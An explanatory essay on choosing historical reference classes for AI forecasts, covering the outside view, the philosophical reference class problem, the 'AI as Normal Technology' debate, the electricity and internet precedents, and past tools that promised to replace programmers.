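# Choosing historical reference classes when arguing about AI capability trajectories

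## What a reference class is and why its choice is disputed

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the present one and uses as a guide to how it will turn out. For example, insurers price a life policy using the death records of people the same age as the customer, and transport planners budget for a railway using the costs of earlier railways. People who argue about the future of AI also use reference classes, often without the name, when they base a forecast on AI's similarity to electricity or to the expert systems of the 1980s (programs that reasoned from rules written with the help of human specialists).

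A skeptic might compare AI coding tools, which write software from instructions in ordinary language, with web page builders, which write a page's code while the user edits the page as it will look. The skeptic argues that page builders made simple pages cheap to build but companies kept hiring programmers for everything else, so AI coding tools will take over the simple work and stop there. An opponent compares the same tools with the internet, which began as a network for specialists and went on to change how most businesses work, and so expects AI to do the same to programming and then to much else. The two may agree on what the tools can do today and still make different forecasts because they chose different comparisons. So far, neither has given a reason for the comparison beyond the likeness itself.

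A new restaurant can illustrate some terms that help in sorting out such a dispute. The base rate is the share of cases in a reference class that had the outcome in question. If 30 of the last 100 restaurants to open in a town closed within a year, the base rate of early closure is 30%. The outside view is a forecast from the statistics of similar cases, such as using that 30% to predict whether the new restaurant will close, while setting aside its particulars. The inside view is a forecast from the details and mechanisms of the present case, such as working out from the food and the lease whether the restaurant can pay its rent. An analogy is an argument from similarity to one or a few past cases, too few to give a base rate, such as a restaurant on the same corner that lasted 20 years. Trend extrapolation continues a measured series of past values. If the restaurant's takings have grown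 5% a month since opening, extrapolation predicts another 5% next month.

By these definitions, both sides of the coding dispute are arguing by analogy, since each cites a single precedent. The skeptic could build a reference class by grouping web page builders with other tools that promised to let amateurs write software, then counting how many of them reduced the demand for programmers. Until someone does that count, there is no base rate. People on both sides of AI debates still often invoke the "outside view" to lend authority to such comparisons, which has made the term contentious.

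### The curriculum committee

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky worked out the contrast between the two views in the 1970s. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells its best-known illustration, an episode from Kahneman's own career. Kahneman had joined a team of academics and teachers writing a curriculum in a new subject for Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down how many more months the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30.

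One member then asked a colleague, an expert in curriculum development, to recall as many similar projects as he could and how long they had taken to finish from the stage this one had reached. The expert said, with some discomfort, that about 40% of the teams had given up. Of the others, he could recall none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. Asked whether the present team was better than those, he said it was slightly below average in resources and potential. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the result.

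The same expert made both forecasts. He knew the relevant history when he made the first one, but it did not enter into his estimate because he was thinking about this team and the work ahead of it. The two forecasts were far apart. Even the most pessimistic estimate on the slips of paper, two and a half years, was little more than a third of the time the fastest earlier team had needed.

Flyvbjerg, a planning scholar who turned the idea into a working procedure for large construction projects, sets it out in three steps:

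1. Choose a reference class of similar past projects. It has to be broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough that its members are truly comparable with the project at hand.
2. Establish the distribution of outcomes in that class, from credible data on a sufficient number of projects.
3. Place the present project in the distribution to find its most likely outcome.

For the committee, the class was the curriculum teams that the expert could remember. The distribution was a 40% failure rate, with the teams that finished taking seven to ten years. The placement was slightly below average, which suggests a risk of failure somewhat above 40% and, if the team did finish, a completion time toward the long end of the range. This third step pulls the forecaster's own best guess toward the class average and widens the range of outcomes the forecaster considers plausible.

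The procedure does not require anyone to foresee which particular setback will cause the delay. Flyvbjerg argues that this is its advantage, because planners who don't have to imagine the course of a project can't imagine it too favorably. Flyvbjerg also reports an experiment in which students entering college expected, on average, to do better than 84% of their peers, which cannot be true of the average student. Another group first answered questions about their own entrance scores and those of their peers, facts that both groups already knew. Their average rating was 20% lower, though still overconfident.

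The committee story is a single anecdote, and the expert supplied his statistics from memory, without counting the teams or checking which ones he had forgotten. Whether such forecasts do well across many cases is a separate question with its own evidence. Nobody on the committee disputed the reference class, so the story also leaves out a difficulty that matters a great deal for AI. Someone might have proposed all school textbooks, or all projects by teams of academics, and the expert's figures would not have applied to either class.

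### One case, many classes

The English logician John Venn observed in the nineteenth century that any single thing or event has an indefinite number of properties and therefore belongs to an indefinite number of classes. His example was the chance that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, would live to sixty-one. Fifty-year-old Englishmen reach that age at one rate and people with tuberculosis at another, and Smith belongs to both groups. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class. To state a probability for a single future event, we have to assign the event to a class, and different classes yield different probabilities.

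Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, also uses a man named John Smith as an example, and asks whether he will be alive in ten years. We expect the survival rate to change as we move from humans to Americans, to American males, to forty-two-year-old American males, to those who work as steeplejacks, and finally to those steeplejacks who have advanced lung cancer. Smith belongs to all of these classes. Dividing the last class further by eye color, or by whether their license plate numbers are even, presumably would not change the rate. Salmon calls a property statistically relevant when dividing the class by it changes the frequency of the outcome.

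Salmon also describes a case with two urns. The left urn holds only red balls, and the right urn holds red, white and blue balls in equal numbers. The next draw will come from the right urn, where one third of draws are red. But that draw may also belong to a series that alternates between the urns, in which two thirds of draws are red. Both frequencies are correct, and the draw belongs to both classes. Nobody would be misled here, because we can see which urn the draw comes from and we know that this is what matters. John Smith's doctor also has a good idea of what matters, but a forecaster of technology may have very little idea which features of a case do.

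Reichenbach concluded that probability, strictly speaking, applies only to sequences of events. When we speak of the probability of one event, we transfer to it a number that belongs to a sequence, and Reichenbach called the resulting meaning "fictitious". Richard von Mises, another founder of the frequency theory, went further and refused to make the transfer. Hubert (2020), in *Reviving Frequentism*, quotes von Mises on the probability of winning a battle, which had no place in the theory because there was no suitable collection of battles. This position is consistent, but it doesn't help a general estimate the chance of winning. Reichenbach and Salmon both proposed rules for how wide a class should be, but neither thought the rules would always single out one class.

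### Whether every theory of probability has the problem

Philosophers long regarded the reference class problem as a defect of frequentism, the view that a probability is a relative frequency in some class or sequence. In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that each of the main rival theories has its own version of the problem, so a forecaster cannot avoid it by adopting a different view of what probabilities are.

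The classical theory divides the number of favorable outcomes by the number of equally possible ones, so the answer depends on how we partition the possibilities. The logical theory treats a probability as a relation between a hypothesis and a body of evidence, so "Smith is forty-two" and "Smith is forty-two and has lung cancer" support his survival to different degrees. The propensity theory treats a probability as the tendency of a physical arrangement to produce a result, so somebody has to specify the arrangement. Salmon had already noticed that wherever a frequentist speaks of selecting the reference class, the propensity theorist can read "specifying the nature of the chance setup".

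The remaining theory is that probabilities are degrees of belief. In the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti's version, a person's degrees of belief need only be consistent with one another. This avoids the reference class problem because any consistent set of numbers is as acceptable as any other. Hájek calls accounts of this type "no-theory" theories and objects that they can't guide decisions. The skeptic and the opponent in the coding dispute could each hold consistent beliefs, and the theory would give no reason to act on one forecast rather than the other. Hájek argues that any theory informative enough to guide a decision faces the reference class problem.

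Hájek then divides the problem in two. The metaphysical part is whether an event has one true probability at all. Hájek thinks we can dissolve it by treating conditional probability as the basic notion. John Smith then has no single probability of reaching sixty-one, only a probability given that he is an Englishman of fifty, or given that he is also consumptive. The epistemological part is which of these probabilities Smith should use when deciding whether to buy a pension. Hájek concedes that this practical problem remains.

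One reply is to use science to pick the class. Hubert argues that a physical theory of the process behind a sequence determines how the sequence would continue, and so which frequency is the right one. This is convincing for coins and urns. But Hubert also quotes Salmon's earlier remark that the basic problem concerns sequences for which we lack such physical knowledge, and the spread of new technologies is surely such a case.

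A more radical reply is that there is no right reference class. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) argues that every probability is the output of a prediction method, which combines an abstraction, the choice of which features of the situation to keep, with a predictor, a rule that turns those features into a number. In Höltgen's example, doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. Presumably they treated her as a woman with a particular genetic mutation and looked up how often such women get the disease. Other doctors might use other categories. The figure was a legitimate statement of her risk, but it depended on a model. On this account, so does every other probability, including the one-in-six chance of rolling a given number on a die.

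Höltgen also thinks that Hájek's conditional probabilities do not go far enough. Two mortality tables may give different figures for consumptive Englishmen of fifty, so even an agreed description of Smith does not settle the number. If no number is uniquely correct, Höltgen concludes, the reference class problem is "not actually a problem". What we should ask of a prediction method is calibration, meaning that over a given set of events the predictions add up to the number of events that happen:

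p₁ + p₂ + … + p_d = y₁ + y₂ + … + y_d

If a calibrated forecaster gives 100 events a probability of 0.6 each, about 60 of them should occur. Different methods may be calibrated on different sets of events, so we choose the one we expect to be calibrated on the set we care about.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that AI has a true reference class and that one side has found it. It helps less with Hájek's practical question. A method's past record counts in its favor only if the events it predicted correctly resemble the events we now want to predict, and judging that resemblance means choosing a class. Höltgen accepts that the inference assumes the future will be like the past in the relevant way, and that it takes experience to acquire a sensible notion of similarity. Still, the argument now has an empirical part, because the two sides can ask which way of forecasting has worked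 before, and on what.

### Why AI makes the choice harder

Life insurers face the reference class problem too, but it rarely troubles them because they have millions of records, their customers die at a steady rate, and they don't need to be right about any particular customer. The 2025 paper *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues more generally that purely statistical tools can go a long way toward minimizing the problem when a forecaster makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. Someone asking how far and how fast AI will advance is asking about an individual case.

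The number of precedents is also small. Höltgen gives a formula for how far a limited sample of predictions can mislead us about a method. Of all the samples of d predictions drawn from a larger population, at most a share of exp(−dε²/2) will understate the method's average error by ε or more. Suppose a method's probabilities are 20 percentage points too high on average. The chance that a sample will show an average error under 5 points is at most about 10% for 200 predictions and 0.4% for 500. Someone who collects technologies comparable to AI may find only ten, and for ten the upper limit is 89%, which is too high to give much assurance that the method is sound. Höltgen similarly concedes that we can't expect calibration on grave decisions that a person faces only a few times, such as choosing a cancer treatment.

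Flyvbjerg argues that the outside view helps most with projects that are new to the people planning them but use well-known technology. A city building its first metro, for example, can look at the metros of other cities. Flyvbjerg grants that the right reference class is harder to choose when the technology is new, and that a forecast from precedents may miss outcomes more extreme than any precedent. This second point is not evidence that an unprecedented outcome is coming, though people who expect AI to break with history sometimes cite it as support.

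Long-range forecasts also take years to check. Kahneman's committee needed eight years to find out which of the expert's two forecasts was better, and nobody can score a forecast of AI's effect on employment in 2040 until about 2040. Forecasters therefore get little feedback on the long-range predictions that people care most about. They get more on short-range ones, such as how a model will do on a given test next spring, but a good record there supports a forecast for 2040 only if the two kinds of question are alike in the ways that matter. The size of a historical precedent also depends on when it is measured. A historian who assessed the internet's effect in 1995 would have recorded a much smaller one than a historian who assessed it in 2015.

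The hardest part is that people disagree about what AI is a case of. An AI coding tool is a program that helps people write programs and also a technology that firms in every industry can buy, just as Smith is both a steeplejack and an American. The skeptic's class follows from the first description and the opponent's from the second. Salmon's test would be the natural way to choose between them. Suppose the opponent points out that AI tools have kept improving at the very work that web page builders left to professionals. That difference may be relevant, like Smith's lung cancer, or irrelevant, like his license plate. An insurer can find out whether a trait is relevant by dividing the death records by that trait and comparing the rates. To do the same for AI, the two sides would need a good number of past tools that kept improving in this way, a good number that did not, and an agreed record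 of what became of each.

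## Stating what is being forecast: capability, adoption or economic effect

Before two people can agree on what became of past technologies, they have to agree on the outcome variable, the measurable thing that a forecast is about. In the dispute over coding tools, the skeptic's precedent concerns how many programmers companies employed after web page builders arrived, while the opponent's concerns how many people and businesses came to use the internet. Both accounts of the past could be right. AI could also follow both precedents if coding tools spread to nearly every firm and those firms kept hiring programmers.

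Forecasts about AI use at least six outcome variables, and people often don't say which one they mean.

| Outcome variable | Example of a measure | Precedents with a useful record |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (what a system can do when tested) | Score on a test, or the length of task a model can finish | Earlier AI methods and earlier trends in test results |
| Diffusion (spread through firms and households) | Share of adults or firms using AI, and for how many hours | Electric motors, personal computers, the internet |
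| Productivity | Output per hour of work | Factory electrification, office computers |
| Employment | Jobs and wages in an occupation | Tools that promised to replace programmers |
| Share prices | Market value of AI companies | Internet companies around 2000 |
| Harm | Death rates or living standards during the change | Early farming, early factories, vaccines |

Most precedents help with only one or two of these rows. Historians know a good deal about when factories bought electric motors and how output then changed, but little of that would help predict a language model's score on a mathematics test next year.

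### The "normal technology" argument

Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, class AI with electricity and the internet as a general-purpose technology, one used in most industries. They regard both precedents as transformative. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its large economic and social effects will take decades. They argue against the view of AI as something like a new species that may become superintelligent. They present their account as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

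The argument of *AI as Normal Technology* depends on separating four stages. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation is the development of products that use those methods. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises. Narayanan, in slides with the same title, matches each stage to a kind of evidence: benchmarks for methods, trials of how much a product helps its users, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the later adaptation of firms and institutions. A high benchmark score is therefore evidence only about invention.

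Kapoor and Narayanan give reasons for delay at every stage. New methods need researchers who explore unfashionable ideas, but AI researchers have tended to crowd around popular ones, as when the field neglected neural networks for decades. Turning a method into a dependable product takes time when mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, since better driving allowed more realistic trials, which produced better data. This took over two decades because safety limited how far developers could expand each round of trials. Much of what organizations know is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the learning in each industry or even each company.

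Adoption is slowest where errors hurt people. "Against Predictive Optimization" lists about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One cautionary case is a sepsis prediction tool from the hospital software company Epic, which did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it could use information that came after the diagnosis.

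Adopting AI often requires people to change their habits. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it infrequently, so their use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. Forecasters who look at the share of users will therefore think adoption is much further along than those who look at the share of work hours.

### What the class says about capability

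*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which the two authors published in September 2025, clarifies their earlier paper. Many readers had warmed to their view after being disappointed by GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August. The authors called this strange, because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. Neither a weak release nor a breakthrough should therefore change whether people agree with them. Anyone who cites the paper as a reason to think AI will soon stop improving has misread it, as has anyone who thinks an impressive new mathematical proof by an AI refutes it.

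Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that they sorted technologies into normal and abnormal ones and put AI with the normal ones. They say only that we should treat AI as we treat other powerful general-purpose technologies. But they expect AI's effects to take decades because those of electricity, computers and the internet did, so in this report's terms they are still choosing a reference class, at least for diffusion and economic effect.

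*AI as Normal Technology* predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. It argued that skilled forecasters already come close to the limit of what anyone can predict, a claim that the history of electricity can't support or refute. A 2026 reply, *ai is not normal technology*, cited work by the Forecasting Research Institute in which language models had already passed the median public forecaster and, on a linear extrapolation, would match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. Matching them wouldn't falsify the prediction, but it would leave much less room for it to hold.

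Slow diffusion could limit capability in one way. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, the paper implies that each round of AI progress will have to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one, because developers need the experience that comes from real use. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", in which AI soon begins to improve itself, disputes this premise. Its 2025 reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so a driver doesn't necessarily need two decades' worth of experience. This is a disagreement about how efficiently future AI systems will learn, and the precedent of electric motors can't settle it because motors did not learn from being used.

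### Which adopters to watch

The AI Futures Project also disputes the adoption forecast itself, objecting mainly that Kapoor and Narayanan look at the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis predictor, but doctors can type a treatment plan into a chatbot without asking anyone. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Kapoor and Narayanan's guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. Surveys that ask different people about different kinds of use can produce figures this far apart, and neither figure shows how often doctors changed a treatment because of what they read.

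The AI Futures Project gives most weight to the AI companies, which face little regulation, know how to use the tools, and can apply each model to building the next. The group argues that if this loop speeds up enough, it will produce systems that can remove the other obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that the main bottlenecks lie outside the systems, in institutions and the physical world, and that better technical design can't remove them. They concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves such self-improvement. Because dynamos could not design better dynamos, the record of how farms and factories adopted electricity offers little guidance on this crux of the disagreement.

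*ai is not normal technology* argues that slow adoption tells us about institutions, not about the technology they are adopting. Earlier technologies complemented human thought, whereas AI emulates it, so the essay suggests that AI may belong in a new category and not with electricity. This is a fair point about capability, but a forecast of economic effect has to include institutions because they determine much of that effect. The essay partly concedes this, judging Kapoor and Narayanan "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labor market will be unrecognizable in 2035. It then says that this isn't the question, and asks instead whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did, which the two sides could still dispute even if they agreed on every figure for 2035.

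### Electricity in the factory

Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in New York in 1882. Around 1900, steam engines still supplied about 80% of the capacity for driving machinery in American manufacturing (Devine, 1983). Electricity's share reached just over half in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929 (Paul David and Gavin Wright, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, 1999).

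David and Wright measure productivity as total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined inputs of capital and labor. In US manufacturing, it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, or less than 35% in total. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by 76%, or more than 5% a year. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, so the acceleration was not limited to a few industries.

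The delay had a lot to do with factory buildings. In a steam-powered factory, an engine turned heavy overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. Owners who bought electric motors often used them at first to turn sections of the old shafting, with each motor driving a group of machines. Replacing a factory that still worked didn't pay. The larger gains came when owners built new plants and gave each machine its own motor. Without the shafts, the buildings could be lighter and have a single story. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and alter one department without stopping the others.

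Changes outside the factory mattered too. The price of power fell substantially after about 1914 as utilities built large central stations, partly because political changes had freed them from regulation by town governments. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and Congress then restricted it. By the early 1920s, industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade before, and employers hired more selectively and kept workers longer. David and Wright argue that the technology alone can't explain the surge. A forecaster who uses electricity's 37-year delay, from 1882 to 1919, is therefore using a figure that also reflects the effects of a world war and a change in immigration law.

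The forecast also depends on the date we count from. If we count 37 years from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, AI's productivity surge begins around 2059. We could instead expect the surge when use passes 50%, as happened with electricity. In 2024, AI was already close to that point by the share of American adults who had used generative AI, but far from it by the share of work hours spent using it. Work hours are the closer comparison, because electricity's share measured the power that drove machines, not the number of people who had tried it.

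Some causes of the delay probably apply to AI and others don't. People reach AI through computers they already own, so nobody has to rebuild a factory to start using it. In their guide, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster. But firms will still have to reorganize work around the technology, and manufacturers took decades to learn how to do that with electric motors.

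### The internet, measured three ways

Suppose someone in early 2000 had wanted to forecast the internet's next few years. The number of users rose from about 400 million in 2000 to about a billion in 2005. If the forecast is about the number of users, the internet is a precedent for rapid growth that financial trouble did not interrupt.

The productivity record is more complicated. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere "but in the productivity statistics". The figures in *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, support him: US output per hour grew 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973, but only 1.2% a year between 1979 and 1997, while firms were buying computers in large numbers. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) put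 growth at 0.83% a year for 1988 to 1996 and noted a recent return to around 2%. Official figures later showed about 2.7% a year from 2000 to 2007, then about 1.5% up to 2019. The precedent is therefore a long wait, roughly a decade of faster growth, and then a slowdown. These figures cover the whole economy, so they don't isolate the internet's contribution.

Technology share prices collapsed. The Nasdaq Composite, an American index with many technology companies, fell 78%, from about 5,049 at the close on March 10, 2000 to about 1,114 on October 9, 2002, and did not regain its peak until 2015. Someone who says that "AI is like the internet" could mean any of these three histories, so a listener can't tell what is being forecast until the speaker names the variable.

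A share price reflects the profits that investors expect, so the crash does not by itself show that the technology failed. Suppose investors buy a company's shares expecting its profits to grow 50% a year for five years, to about 7.6 times their starting level, but profits grow 25% a year and roughly triple. If investors value the company by its profits in the fifth year, the shares were worth only about 40% of what they paid, and the price falls by about 60% even though the company has done well. Prices can also fall because competition passes the benefits on to customers, or because credit becomes more expensive.

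A crash can still slow a technology down. AI developers need a great deal of money for computing, and if investors withdrew it, companies would train fewer large models and progress would slow. We would look for evidence of that slowdown in test results and in use. By the same reasoning, a rise in AI share prices is weak evidence that AI is getting better. In January 2000, two months before dot-com share prices peaked, David expected enthusiasts to see the distant future clearly but overlook the immediate obstacles, and other people to dismiss the technology as hype when it disappointed.

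### AI on the same measures

As of late 2026, more than a billion people use AI. In May, the business newsletter AI to ROI (2026) reported that Anthropic expected $10.9 billion in second-quarter revenue and its first quarterly operating profit.

The AI Futures Project suggests that what people will pay is the simplest measure of how much AI matters to them, and its 2025 reply described that spending as growing historically fast. The sums are still small beside the whole economy. At $10.9 billion a quarter, Anthropic would take in about $44 billion a year, or about 0.15% of an American economy of roughly $30 trillion, and some of its customers are abroad. Wider economic effects were harder to see. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, took average economic growth and unemployment below 5% as signs that AI was so far behaving like a normal general-purpose technology.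 The electricity precedent would lead us to expect these signs early on, but we would also expect them if a large effect were about to begin, so they do little to separate the two views.

### Harm during the transition

Thompson agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about jobs but disagrees about danger, pointing to cyberattacks and biological weapons. They replied in May 2026 that they had never used the same argument for both. Their forecast about jobs rests on how slowly organizations adopt technology. Attackers don't need to wait for any organization, so their case on misuse rests on whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society prepares. The reference class of electricity and the internet therefore doesn't show that harm from misuse will be slow to arrive.

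The risk researcher David Manheim accepts the comparison between AI and past technological revolutions but finds it discouraging. In *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* (2026), Manheim argues that the two largest revolutions hurt most of the people who lived through their early stages. Farming produced more food and larger populations, but also about ten thousand years of worse health and shorter lives. Industry brought cheap goods, but also pollution, disease and dangerous work, and deaths rose in the middle of the nineteenth century, especially among children in towns. Manheim doesn't dispute the long-run benefits. But people who cite the industrial revolution as a hopeful precedent usually measure living standards a century or more later, after most of the people it harmed had died.

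Manheim also considers exceptions, such as vaccines and modern sanitation, which helped people almost at once. Refrigeration, washing machines and bicycles arguably did too. The proposed explanation is that some technologies do good directly, while those that change how people produce things and coordinate tend to benefit the powerful first. AI seems to belong mostly in the second group, although it also has medical uses.

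Manheim's forecast assumes that superintelligent AI exists in 2040 and that people who favor such technology agree the outcome is at least moderately good. Under those conditions, Manheim gives 2:1 odds (about 67%) that there will be widespread agreement that AI was clearly net negative for some period along the way. This is a weaker claim than the essay's title suggests, since a short bad period would satisfy it. Manheim adds that the harmful phase could be brief, given that its length fell from about ten thousand years for farming to closer to a hundred for industry, but that it could also include a catastrophe such as a nuclear war.

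The evidence is thin, as Manheim partly admits. A commenter objected that large cities were deadly and child labor was normal long before factories, so some of the harm may have predated them. Manheim replied that pollution data from early industrial areas clearly show great harm. The evidence for the other cases is even weaker. Manheim asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations, and it added writing, iron, and a combined category of electricity, computing and telecommunications to the original two. Manheim then asked it whether there was "a plausible case" that each had been net negative for most of the people it first affected, and acknowledged that the question was leading. A chatbot could probably make such a case for almost any technology, so five plausible cases out of five do not establish a base rate of 100%.

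## Collecting the cases: tools that were meant to replace programmers

A base rate needs a more careful list of cases than the one Manheim got from a chatbot. Skeptics of AI coding tools could compile one, because the computer industry has repeatedly promised software that would make programmers unnecessary since the 1950s. The developer Turkovic covers COBOL, fourth-generation languages, CASE tools, web page builders and no-code platforms in a blog history of these promises, and concludes that AI will change programmers' work but not eliminate it.

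To count these cases, we need to know what each tool's promoters promised, how far the tool got, and what then happened to programmers. We know from a 1958 survey how widely programmers used FORTRAN, but for most of the later tools we have to rely on the memories of people who worked with them. Turkovic gives no sales or productivity figures.

### FORTRAN and COBOL

In the early 1950s, programmers wrote almost everything in machine language, the numeric instructions that a processor carries out, or in assembly language, which gives those instructions short names. People used the term "automatic programming" for systems that took over some of this work. Backus (1981), in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, recalls that programmers thought little of these systems. Most larger ones slowed the computer by a factor of five or ten. Some promoters also advertised an almost human ability to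 understand what the user wanted, though their systems were awkward programs that did clerical chores.

John Backus led the team that built FORTRAN for the IBM 704 computer. A FORTRAN programmer writes formulas in something close to ordinary algebra, and a program called a compiler translates them into machine instructions. FORTRAN was meant to save money. A computing center spent at least as much on programmers as on the computer, and a quarter to a half of the computer's time went to debugging, so programming and debugging could account for three quarters of the center's costs. In 1954 the team predicted that FORTRAN would virtually eliminate coding and debugging. It also wanted engineers and scientists to write their own programs. The team worked mostly on making the translated programs fast, because it feared that users would reject a system whose programs ran only half as fast as hand-written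 ones.

IBM sent FORTRAN to its customers in April 1957. In one simple job that the team described that year, a programmer with one day of training wrote 47 statements in four hours, and the compiler turned them into about 1,000 machine instructions. In April 1958, over half of 26 surveyed installations used FORTRAN for more than half of their problems. By that fall, about 18 months after its release, FORTRAN was producing more than half of the machine instructions for the 66 or so 704s in use, a job that experienced programmers had thought no machine could do well.

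Grace Hopper, who ran the automatic programming department at the computer maker UNIVAC, described programming as a chain of specialists, in which a programmer planned the solution and a "coder" turned the plan into machine instructions. In 1954 she argued that the computer would replace the coder's function first. But few organizations had separate coders. At an MIT conference that summer, only 8 of more than 50 participants said that their groups separated the two jobs. Compilers therefore took over one task within a job, and employers kept hiring people to do the rest.

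COBOL was a 1959 business language to which CODASYL, a committee of computer makers and users, gave English words such as MOVE and ADD. Turkovic says the aim was for business managers to read programs and eventually write them. Managers generally did not take up programming. But Haldar, a blogger who compares the arrival of compilers with that of AI coding tools, says companies could turn people without a technical background into useful COBOL programmers in a few months. In a 1965 briefing for managers, the computer maker Honeywell admitted that a skilled assembly programmer could still write faster programs than the COBOL compiler produced, then asked how many such programmers the average installation had or needed. Billions of lines of COBOL still run in banks, insurance companies and governments.

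### Fourth-generation languages and CASE tools

In 1982 the computing writer James Martin published *Application Development Without Programmers*. In the preface, which Willison quotes in a piece also titled *Application development without programmers*, Martin reasoned that computers had become cheaper than people and the number of programmers per computer was shrinking fast, so most computers would have to work "at least in part without programmers". He expected new "nonprocedural" languages to make this possible and many programmers to resist them.

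These fourth-generation languages, or 4GLs, included FOCUS, NOMAD and RAMIS. A user could ask for total sales by region, and the software would work out how to find the records and add them up. Turkovic recalls vendors promising that departments would build their own applications and that development would take a tenth of the time or less. The tools worked well for reports and simple databases, and Microsoft Access later let millions of people build working applications without conventional programming. But 4GLs worked badly when the business rules were intricate, when speed mattered, or when an application had to work with other systems, and their most sophisticated users turned out to be specialist developers.

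Martin's arithmetic held up better than the forecast about languages. Most computers now run without a programmer nearby, and Brooks (1986) had already identified the main reason in *No Silver Bullet*. The buyer of a $2 million computer in 1960 could afford another $250,000 for a custom payroll program. The buyer of a $50,000 office machine in the 1980s could not, so they adapted the firm's payroll procedures to a ready-made package. One team of programmers could then supply thousands of offices. But Martin was wrong about the industry supplying those offices, which went on hiring programmers.

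In the late 1980s, vendors of computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools promised that an analyst could diagram a business's data and processes and the tool would generate the whole application. Companies invested millions, and projects spent months on drawing. Turkovic, who remembers the consultants arriving with their diagrams, says the generated code was often bloated and inefficient and that people struggled to keep the diagrams up to date as requirements changed. The diagrams had become another programming language, and getting them right was at least as hard as writing the code. By the mid-1990s most companies had lost interest. Model-driven architecture, a similar attempt in the early 2000s, had faded by the 2010s, apart from some specialized uses.

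Brooks had predicted in 1986 that attempts to program by drawing diagrams would fail. Supporters of the idea pointed to chip design, where computer graphics had been a great help. Brooks replied that a chip is a layered, flat object, so a drawing shows what matters about it. A program has several structures at once, such as the order of its steps and the movement of its data, and no single drawing shows them all. He made this forecast, which was correct, before the CASE boom had run its course, and he based it on the nature of software.

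### Web page builders and no-code platforms

Vermeer Technologies released the web page builder FrontPage in 1995, and Microsoft bought the company the next year for $133 million. Shane Larrabee of FatLab Web Support, who has built websites since 1998, recalls that FrontPage's code was so bloated and nonstandard that professionals could recognize a FrontPage site at once. Some clients' sites worked only in Microsoft's browser.

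Dreamweaver, a rival from Macromedia, also wrote untidy code, but it let the user switch to the code and repair it. The developers Larrabee respected drafted pages visually and then cleaned them up by hand, so a tool meant for amateurs became one for professionals. Microsoft released its last version of FrontPage in 2003. Amateurs moved on to systems such as WordPress, which they could extend with plugins. By 2014, WordPress users had downloaded plugins more than a billion times.

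Larrabee describes a client who paid a freelancer $20,000 for a new site. It turned out to be a page builder with about fifty plugins, and it was too slow for the advertising campaigns it had to support. Stories like this show where the tools fail, but not how often. Larrabee sells website support, so someone who made an adequate page for a village choir in FrontPage would have had no reason to call.

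No-code platforms such as Bubble, Webflow and Microsoft's Power Platform spread from about 2015. Users assemble an application from ready-made parts on the screen and set rules for how the parts interact. Vendors said "citizen developers", employees outside the IT department, would clear the department's backlog. Turkovic credits the platforms with success in simple applications and automated office routines. Users run into trouble when they need something the platform doesn't offer, or when many people use the application at once. The platforms are still in use, and Turkovic says the market for developers has kept growing.

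### Brooks's reason to expect a repeat

A forecaster would want to know whether these tools fell short for a common reason, and Brooks offers one. *No Silver Bullet* divides the difficulty of making software into two parts. Essential difficulty is working out what the software must do, as a precise structure of data, rules and interactions. Accidental difficulty is expressing that structure in a programming language and making it run on a particular machine. Tools remove accidental difficulty, but Brooks says the hard thing is "deciding what to say, not saying it".

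The limit on what a tool can achieve then follows from arithmetic. If accidental work takes a share *a* of a programmer's time, a tool that removes all of it multiplies output by

1 / (1 − *a*)

When *a* is one half, such a tool can at most double output. A tenfold gain is possible only if accidental work takes up at least nine tenths of the time, and Brooks doubted that it still did by 1986. Most observers credited high-level languages such as FORTRAN with at least a fivefold gain. By the same formula, that means these languages removed at least 80% of the work of programming in machine language, which left less for later tools to remove.

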